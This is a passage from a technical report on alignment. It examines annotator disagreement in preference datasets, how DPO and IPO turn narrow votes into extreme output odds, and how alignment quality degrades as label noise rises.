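These shares depend on how many people voted. Even if 90% of a population prefers A, four random annotators will disagree 34% of the time, ignoring ties. So a figure of 39% doesn't mean that the public is evenly divided on 39% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues also count only the pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Near-ties probably don't explain these disagreements, since annotators on both sides saw a large difference.

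### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators diverged, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the list in the same way.

| Cause | What the annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
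| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
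| Refuse or refuse | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Researchers already knew that annotators favour long answers on average, but these votes show that individuals often differ about how long an answer should be.

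Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with more than 75% of cases influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They present this as a challenge to the usual assumption that dissenting votes are noise. The table supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. The "errors" it lists are faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators miss and others consider minor. It has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text. If that happened on a pair with one long and one short response, a researcher looking for a reason could plausibly attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

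The percentages are also rough, because they come from hand-labelling about a hundred pairs per dataset. This leaves the larger figures uncertain by about ten points either way. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Still, a sensible reason for preferring the losing response was usually easy to find, which is strong evidence against treating every minority vote as a mistake.

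### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model that reflected its annotators would score the favoured response much higher when they agree and only slightly higher when they split. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs. They measured decisiveness as the probability the model assigned to whichever response it scored higher, so the lowest possible value was 0.5.

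On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels averaged 0.79 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice and 0.80 on divided pairs. It averaged 0.66 even where most annotators declared a tie. Training on every individual vote lowered the average for agreed pairs to 0.67 but did not make the model better at identifying divided pairs.

The result was less stark for a HelpSteer2 model that was also trained on majority-style aggregated labels but predicted the 1-to-5 scores directly. Its predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on divided pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap on divided pairs was almost midway between the other two, marginally closer to the gap on agreed pairs.

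The researchers then tested whether a small lead could serve as a warning of divergence. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, so greater size didn't solve the problem.

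Part of the difficulty comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred whether nobody can tell the two apart or half the population strongly prefers each one.

### Scores with a spread

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that predicts a normal distribution of scores for each response. The mean μ represents the response's average appeal, and the standard deviation σ represents how much people differ about it. The difference between the two scores is then also normally distributed:

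$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

An annotator who likes A will probably also like a similar B, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, its value depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to negative differences, which favor B. Training fits the model's predicted probabilities of these outcomes to the votes.

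Suppose A leads by 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about half of annotators will call a tie and half will slightly prefer A. With the same average lead but a standard deviation of 1.5, the model predicts a divided population, in which 25% of annotators significantly prefer A and 9% significantly prefer B.

This model ranked responses about as accurately as the ordinary one (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and raised the AUROC for spotting divided pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC was 0.582. A variant that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy.

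An AUROC of 0.615 is a clear improvement, but the detector is still weak because it ranks a divided pair above an agreed one only about six times in ten. Some of its apparent errors may come from the labels, since each pair got only four votes and some agreed pairs would have split if four other people had voted.

### Automated judges have the same blind spot

When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt, the model picked a winner on 73.8% of divided MultiPref pairs, 73.1% of agreed pairs and 42.6% of ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often on divided pairs (57.3%) than on agreed pairs (64.6%), and did so on 51.9% of ties.

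When human annotators were divided between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. In another test, responses that covered several readings of an ambiguous prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, while responses that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. A model that refuses when in doubt or asks what the user means can therefore have a lower win rate under such a judge, even where many people would approve of its behaviour.

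The researchers used their score-distribution model to look for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They read the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive and found 21 where the responses split between complying and refusing. The benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six other cases, one of the responding models asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of capability. This would make the tests fairer to cautious models, but the tests would no longer measure how models handle requests on which people disagree.

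### Do annotators have a preference at all?

So far, this report has treated each vote as evidence of what the annotator wants, unless the vote was a slip. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the answers may not measure preferences. They say standard RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining the votes recovers the truth when people disagree. The work on diverging preferences challenges the last of these assumptions.

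Survey research has found evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Later survey researchers found that answers changed greatly when a questionnaire offered "I don't know". Psychologists call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes.

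The next premise is that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations are on their minds. In some experiments, people chose one option and then gave the rejected one a higher numerical rating. Others chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate. Constructed preferences carry some information about a person's values, but they may not hold in another context.

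Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own definition consistently, so asking the same annotator a question twice won't reveal the difference.

The last premise is that these failures are most common in judgments about values, such as harmfulness or political neutrality, where alignment depends most on human feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from this that developers should check whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

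Most of the psychological evidence comes from surveys and choice experiments rather than comparisons of two texts. The paper concedes this and accepts that annotators probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where one response is clearly better. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how often these failures occur in preference data.

### Repeated and reworded questions

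In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In the most extreme case, one participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, one as a genuine but unsettled view, and four as measurement artifacts, such as a moderate score for a response that only repeated the prompt. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, because the selection left out everyone who answered consistently. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content, which is why they classified all 18 generic exchanges,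 such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants rated replies during conversations, so a score for "You're welcome" might reflect the advice that came before it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a test on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

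Both tests are good evidence that individual ratings can be unstable, but nobody in either test chose between two responses. A person who rates a response 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the same alternative on both days. These data don't show how often pairwise choices would change.

### The filtering experiment

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The *PluriHarms* annotators had not rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They sorted prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

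$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of that annotator's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, which suggests their ratings had some structure. The researchers split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and recorded whether a majority rated each prompt above 50.

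The half of annotators with lower inconsistency rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. This is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the shift that filtering causes. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, so more inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful.

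The majority label changed for 17 prompts when panels came from the more consistent half of the annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The appendix reports these counts without saying how many prompts were in the simulation, so they are hard to relate to the 18.6%. More importantly, the paper has no comparison with a random half of the annotators. Some prompts must be close to the threshold, and any change of panel would reverse the labels of a few of them.

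The measure is also open to question, because ratings within a theme should vary if the prompts do. The dataset includes questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which annotators rated 6 on average, and a question about the personal details in schoolchildren's records, which they rated 51. Both could fall under the theme of privacy. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between them would look less consistent than one who rates everything about privacy as dangerous.

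### Filtering can remove a minority's real views

The best argument against filtering is that it may remove sincere disagreement. The experiment removed the half of the annotators who were more permissive about harm. If their ratings were arbitrary, the filter made the majority's judgment more accurate. But if they really considered fewer prompts harmful, the filter excluded their views and made the result stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering "may discard valid signal along with noise", and they leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

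*PluriHarms* found that perceptions of harm depended on the annotator's traits as well as on the prompt, and that personalised methods predicted people's ratings significantly better than consensus-based methods. Personalisation could not help if each person's answers were pure chance. But it might pick up habits such as always using the top of the scale, so its success doesn't prove that every rating expresses a considered view.

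Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency measure, which suggests that a filter would not single out an identifiable social group. But the filter did single out people with more permissive ratings, and people can share a minority view of harm without sharing an age, income or party.

Asking annotators the same question twice would address the problem more directly than measuring variation within a theme. Someone who gives the same unpopular answer both times has a stable minority view, or at least a stable reading of the question, and a filter based on repeats would keep that person's votes. The paper proposes repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In its worked example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250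 to a $5,000 budget.

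## How training turns a narrow vote into a large penalty

When a response loses a close vote, 40% of people may still prefer it. How much probability it loses in training depends on both the vote and the training objective. Under DPO at a common setting, if 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the trained model writes A about 58 times as often as B.

### Where DPO settles for one pair

Suppose a dataset contains a separate row for each annotator's vote on the same pair, and a share p of the votes went to A. Let h be the log-ratio margin of A over B. The rows that favour B have the same loss as the others with the sign of h reversed, so the average loss is

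$$\mathcal{L}(h) = -\,p \log \sigma(\beta h) \;-\; (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

The votes for A push h up with strength pβσ(−βh), and the votes for B push it down with strength (1 − p)βσ(βh). The two balance when σ(βh) = p, which gives

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, if nothing else constrains the margins, the loss over a whole population is lowest when βh equals the log-odds of the preference for every pair.

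If the reference model was equally likely to write A and B, the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are e^h to 1. This equals the odds in the vote raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a 60% share, which has odds of 1.5, gives the model odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Two votes out of three have odds of 2 and give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At β = 0.5 the same votes give odds of 2.25 and 4, and at β = 1 the model's odds match the vote exactly.

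Some of this amplification is intended. RLHF maximises the score, and only the KL penalty restrains the model, so even a developer who knew that p* was exactly 0.6 would get odds of 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. If a model can give only one answer, it makes sense to give the more popular one. But the vote share is an estimate, and the exponent magnifies its error. With 370 annotators, a developer can estimate a p* of 0.6 to within five percentage points, and the odds could still be anywhere from 7 to 1 up to 488 to 1.

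When the vote is unanimous, the margin has no finite limit. With p = 1, the second term of the loss disappears and nothing pushes h back down, so every step widens the margin. The push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Standard DPO data keep only the winner, so every pair is treated as unanimous, even those that split two to one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also describe methods like DPO as steadily increasing the margin instead of moving it toward a target.

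### Three annotators, four outcomes

Take a pair with p* = 0.6 and ask three people. The result depends heavily on who they are:

| Votes for A | Probability | Odds of A to B, training on every vote | Odds of A to B, training on the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.216 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 of 3 | 0.432 | 1,024 to 1 | No limit |
| 1 of 3 | 0.288 | 1 to 1,024 | No limit in favour of B |
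| 0 of 3 | 0.064 | No limit in favour of B | No limit in favour of B |

None of the four panels leads to the whole population's odds of 58 to 1. The two most common outcomes differ by one person's vote, which changes the resulting odds by a factor of about a million.

Larger panels make unanimity rare on close pairs but not on lopsided ones. Nine annotators are unanimous 1% of the time at p* = 0.6 and 39% of the time at p* = 0.9. At p* = 0.9, the exact optimum with β = 0.1 is already 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so the lack of a limit under a unanimous vote changes less than it would on a close pair.

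### Why β stops restraining the model

β is supposed to keep the trained model close to the reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why it stops doing so when labels look certain. They write preference training as one general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

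Here y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from the distribution that produced the dataset, and τ plays the same role as β. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds function grows without limit as q approaches 1, so raising a preference probability from 0.990 to 0.993 counts for about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. At q = 1, the gain is infinite and no finite penalty can offset it, so the best model gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of τ.

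Few pairs have a population preference of exactly 1, but sampling error makes many of them look that way. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8, where a few votes can put the estimate at 1. With that preference, three annotators would all choose the more popular response 51% of the time. If there is only one annotator, the estimate is always 0 or 1.

A reward model's loss has the same form, so it has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is still more robust because developers regularise reward models in practice, which makes them underfit and keeps their scores finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the score difference stops at 3, raising β from 1 to 3 reduces the odds factor from 20 to 2.7. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

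Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a very small model that chooses among three options. The data contained one vote on each pair, with a beating b, b beating c and a beating c, and the reference model gave all three options equal probability. For every value of τ they tried, DPO had converged on always choosing a after 18,000 steps.

### IPO: a finite target for every pair

Their remedy is to choose a function Ψ that has a limit. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. For a row in the dataset, the loss becomes

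$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where h is again the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss rises on both sides of 1/(2τ), so training narrows a margin that has grown too large. When a share p of the votes favours A, the target for A's margin is +1/(2τ) with weight p and −1/(2τ) with weight 1 − p. A squared loss settles at the average of its targets:

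$$h = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

With the same equal starting odds and both coefficients at 0.1, the two methods give:

| Vote share for A | DPO odds | IPO odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 67% | 1,024 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 80% | About 1 million to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 90% | About 3.5 billion to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 to 1 |

Because h is a linear function of p in IPO, panels that err in opposite directions also offset each other across many similar pairs, even if the model fits each pair separately. For the three-annotator panels, IPO's margin is 5, 1.67, −1.67 or −5. The probability-weighted average is exactly 1, which is the population's margin, whereas DPO's margins have no finite average.

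IPO can be harsher than the table suggests, because β and τ aren't on the same scale. If a developer lowered τ until a 60% share produced a ratio of 58 to 1, a unanimous vote would produce about 640 million to 1. IPO guarantees a limit on the ratio, but how low that limit is depends on the developer's choice of τ.

IPO also does not correct the direction of the error. If the only annotator on a pair with p* = 0.6 happens to prefer B, the target is 148 to 1 in favour of B. The same cap applies to pairs on which everyone really does agree, such as a correct answer and a dangerous one. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with up to four options and left language models for later work.

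### Early stopping and shared parameters

Training a language model arguably differs from fitting a single pair whose margin can move freely, because developers stop after a few passes through the data and all the pairs share one network.

Early stopping keeps margins finite, but they can still be large. If training acts on h directly in small steps, moving βh from 2 to 4 takes about six times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 2, so the margin's growth soon slows. But with β = 0.1, h is ten times βh, so even a small βh means a large h. If a developer stops when the loss on a pair has only halved, from 0.693 to 0.347, βh is already 0.88 and the odds are about 6,700 to 1.

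Shared parameters are a better defence. Imagine 1,000 prompts that ask for gift advice in similar words, each with one vote between a long and a short answer, where 60% of people prefer the long one. A network that treated all the prompts alike would have a single margin, and the votes would work like one large poll, split about 600 to 400, that brought the margin close to 58 to 1. A network that memorised every row would have a separate margin for each pair, and each would keep growing without limit, about 600 in favour of the long answer and 400 in favour of the short one. How much damage single votes do depends on where real training falls between these two cases.

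Comparisons that share a response can also limit how far apart DPO pushes the scores. DPO gives each response one score, so, as Wills and colleagues explain, the score differences taken in a loop around any three responses add up to zero. Suppose people are evenly divided on all three pairs and each pair gets one vote. A quarter of the time the votes form a cycle, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, and DPO gives all three responses equal scores. Otherwise the votes form a consistent order, and there is no finite optimum. A ranking by one person, like those in the InstructGPT data, cannot contain a cycle.

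### A guarantee for short training on noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a theorem about networks with shared parameters whose training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The theorem applies to a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's hinge loss becomes zero once the scaled margin reaches 1.

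The proof uses a simple setting in which the network turns each prompt into a vector and the right response is one of two single tokens. The vectors form two clusters, one for each right response. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and the angle between their centres measures how far apart they are.

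Im and Li consider two kinds of noise. In the first, each label flips independently with probability ε, as if by mistake. In the second, each label is drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model whose score differences are divided by a number ω, so a large ω makes the labels close to coin flips. At ω = 1, this is the same as asking one random member of a Bradley-Terry population, so it models sampling error. The main results hold for both kinds, with small adjustments for the second.

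The guarantee concerns the share of new pairs on which the trained model's margin has the wrong sign. With N training examples, vectors of dimension d and a large enough angle between the clusters, that share is very likely to stay below

$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \quad \text{as long as} \quad \varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

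where c and C are constants. The flip rate ε doesn't appear in the bound itself, only in the condition. Enough data on tightly packed clusters can therefore absorb a lot of random flipping with almost no loss of accuracy. As ε approaches one half, the expected error rises roughly in a straight line to 50%, the level of guessing.

The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, so going from 10% flipped labels to 40% takes about 16 times as many. Loosely packed clusters need even more examples, and the bound may then guarantee nothing. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about 0.00004 at γ = 1/2 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8.

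### How the guarantee holds up in experiments

Im and Li first trained a linear model on artificial data that matched their assumptions, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and 100 runs per setting. Accuracy fell more slowly at low flip rates when the clusters were tight or the training set was large.

They then fine-tuned Llama models on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which contain statements that a model with a certain attitude would or would not endorse. In one, the attitude was a desire to remove safety precautions; in the other, it was a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties who cannot communicate). In Llama-3.1-8B, the average vectors of the two answer groups were 5.1 units apart for the first dataset and 18.3 for the second. As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the safety statements began to decline steadily while accuracy on the acausal-trade statements still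 held.

Robustness also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both datasets more widely and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and was the least robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware method if the separation is small.

These conditions are favourable because thousands of labels support the same simple distinction in a yes-or-no task about one attitude, and the noise is independent of everything else. More data would not cancel a bias that annotators share, such as a taste for long answers. Im and Li checked their assumption about clusters on Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the centre of their group. The clusters are therefore tight, though other distributions would produce the same figures.

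The guarantee is compatible with the argument about β because it counts only the sign of the margin, so a model with h = 0.1 on a pair gets the same credit as one with h = 100. Wills and colleagues use the same measure, which they call contextual preference accuracy, and warn that it doesn't establish that the model writes better responses. In the career example, the reference model's log-probabilities of −42 for A and −40 for B made it about 7.4 times as likely to write B. Raising h to 1 counts as a correct preference for A, even though the model would still be 2.7 times as likely to write B. Shared parameters can thus protect a model's ordering of responses in new pairs while the margins on the training pairs grow far beyond what the votes justify.

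### Rejected responses fall, and chosen ones may fall too

The margin for A over B can become large without A becoming more likely. The DPO loss depends only on h, which grows if A's probability rises, if B's falls, or if both fall and B's falls faster.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.1. Doubling A to 0.8 and leaving B unchanged gives h = 0.69. Halving A to 0.2 and cutting B to 0.001 gives h = 3.9, and therefore a lower loss, because A's probability can rise at most 2.5-fold, to 1, while B's can fall by any factor. The second change also raises the total probability of all other responses from 50% to about 80%.

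The ceiling matters less for long responses, whose probabilities start near zero. A more likely cause there is that two answers to the same prompt often share facts and phrases, so an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other as well. Cho and colleagues list seven earlier papers that found DPO failing to promote chosen responses effectively, and report seeing the same pattern when they trained a language model themselves.

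Making a rejected response less likely is useful if the response was bad, but if it was good, the model loses something that many people wanted. When the annotator in the necklace example picks the long answer, DPO makes the short one less likely with each training step, along with similar short answers to other prompts. In the Canberra example, a slight shift from one wording to the other does no harm, but if both become less likely, the probability goes to text that no annotator has judged, some of which may be wrong.

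DPO can also push unusually hard against a good rejected response. Huang and colleagues describe a pair in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit score was 5.5 higher for the correct one. This gives βh = −5.5, where the DPO update is at 99.6% of its maximum strength, about twice its strength when h is zero.

Several methods try to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. The simplest adds a supervised loss on the chosen response. With the common settings of β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the added loss, Cho and colleagues calculate that this loss pushes the chosen response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Their own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, so driving the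 rejected response's probability toward zero reduces the loss by only a limited amount.

Neither change makes DPO more cautious about a doubtful label. For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the best model under Bounded DPO gives the chosen response probability 1. This is the right result if the chosen response is correct, but it is worse than the result without the change if the label came from the one annotator in three who preferred the weaker response.

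### How much the quality of the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues offer evidence that rejecting good responses does only modest harm, although the argument so far suggests the harm should be large. They scored five responses to each prompt with a reward model, ranked them, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by an automated evaluator and corrected for length. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

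| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, using the second-best of the five responses as the rejected one, instead of the worst, lowered the score by less than three points. Using a low-quality response as the chosen one, instead of the best, lowered it by almost eleven. In another test, when Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the quality gap, the score moved by 0.8 to 1.4 points. They conclude that DPO learns mainly from the chosen responses.

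They also prove that, when β is small and the rejected responses come from the model in training, DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The two methods scored similarly in their experiments, where fine-tuning alone reached 35.8% on UltraFeedback prompts and DPO reached 37.6%.

This is reassuring for cases where a good response loses to a better one. But all the training pairs followed the reward model's ranking, so the main experiments contain no flipped labels. When sampling error flips a label, the worse response becomes the chosen one and the better response becomes the rejected one. In Pan and colleagues' results, lowering the quality of the chosen response does more damage than raising the quality of the rejected one.

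Their theory allows for harm even without a reversal. As the first section explained, DPO multiplies a response's reference probability by (c/r)^(1/β), where c and r are its frequencies among chosen and rejected responses. Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected responses matter little where they differ only in kinds of text that are rarely chosen. That argument doesn't cover a good response that loses narrowly, because similar responses win other comparisons. If short answers make up 40% of chosen responses and 60% of rejected ones, then at β = 0.1 DPO cuts their probability by a factor of 58 relative to a style that is chosen as often as it is rejected.

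An average win rate could hide such a loss, because a model that has stopped writing short answers may still win if the judge favors long ones.

### Predictions for pairs that nobody compared

Large margins also affect comparisons that aren't in the dataset. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two known preferences determine a third. If people have compared A with C and C with B, the odds for A over B are the product of the other two:

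$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} \times \frac{p_{CB}}{1-p_{CB}}$$

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask how much an error in one known preference changes the prediction. The rate of change is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{CB}\,(1-p_{CB})}{(p_{AC} + p_{CB} - 2\,p_{AC}\,p_{CB} - 1)^2}$$

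and it can be arbitrarily large when the known preferences are close to 0 or 1.

In the paper's example, a dataset has p_AC = 0.99 and p_CB = 0.02, so A and B both beat C almost every time. The exact prediction for A over B is 0.67. Two models learn slightly different values of p_AC, 0.9999 and 0.9801, and the same value of p_CB. The paper gives their predictions for A over B as about 0.96 and 0.50. The second figure is right, but the first should be 0.995, because the odds are 9,999 × (0.02/0.98) = 204. With this correction, a difference of two percentage points in p_AC moves the prediction by 49 points, rather than the roughly 46 implied by the paper's figures.

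Extreme preferences cause this only in certain combinations. At p_AC = 0.99 and p_CB = 0.02, the rate of change is about 22. At p_AC = 0.99 and p_CB = 0.98, it is about 0.02, because A almost always beats C and C almost always beats B, so A's win over B is hardly in doubt. The prediction is sensitive when A and B are both good responses that beat a poor response C, because it then depends on the small difference between two scores that are both far above C's.

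By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region, the rate of change exceeds 2 for about 7% of all combinations of the two probabilities and exceeds 10 for about 0.3%. These percentages weight every combination equally, but training on labels that record only the winner drives predictions toward 0 and 1, where the sensitive combinations are.

Ordinary sampling error is enough to distort the prediction. Suppose 99 of 100 people prefer A to C, and 98 of another 100 prefer B to C. The predicted preference for A over B is 0.67. If two people in the first group had preferred C instead of one, it would be 0.50, and if none had, it would be 1. With three annotators per pair, both votes would usually be unanimous. The data would then not determine a finite score for A or B relative to C, and the model's predicted preference between A and B would depend on details such as how long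 training ran.

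## How much alignment suffers as labels get noisier

A single flipped label can push a margin far in the wrong direction, but a network that shares its parameters across thousands of pairs may average out random flips. Researchers test which effect is larger by training the same model on labels with different amounts of noise and comparing the results.

### Win rates from 5% to 50% noise

Gao and colleagues published what they describe as the first quantitative relation between noise rates and alignment performance. They tested summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying helpfully in dialogue (Anthropic's helpfulness data). For each task, they aligned a fine-tuned 770-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google language model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preference pairs, stood in for true human preferences.

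The small model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers randomly grouped them into four pairs. A simulated annotator labelled each pair according to the large model's scores, except for a controlled share that it labelled the opposite way. After DPO training at β = 0.5, the large model compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's. The noise rate is therefore the share of training labels that contradict the final judge's scores, and no human dataset can reach 0%.

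Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate was above one half. At 50%, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below one half.

The paper's abstract mentions only the 30-point drop, and others have repeated it without the range. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *When Human Preferences Flip* that a 10% increase in flips can reduce the win rate by 30%. A drop that large occurs only near the end of the curve, where the labels lose their remaining information. When noise rises from 10% to 20%, the figure overstates the loss at least threefold.

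The shape arises because each wrong label cancels a correct one. If a share ε of labels is wrong, the average pull toward the better response shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its full strength, which is 0.8 at 10% noise, 0.4 at 30%, 0.2 at 40% and 0.1 at 45%. In the theory of Im and Li, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of this number, so 10% noise takes about 1.6 times as much data as clean labels, and 45% noise takes 100 times as much.

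### Where human labels fall on the curve

How much this matters depends on how noisy real labels are. Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier work on human annotators, reward models and AI judges. Most rates were between 15% and 37%, and one dataset reached about 41%. Taken at face value, these rates would put most preference data on the flat part of the curve or just past it.

However, these rates measure disagreement with some reference, and they overstate the noise if that reference is another annotator. Two people who disagree on 27% of pairs, as the InstructGPT labellers did, may each disagree with the majority on only 16%.

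### The noise that DPO already assumes

Gao and colleagues simulated three kinds of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed error to each response's score and picks whichever response then scores higher. Stochastic noise picks the first response with probability

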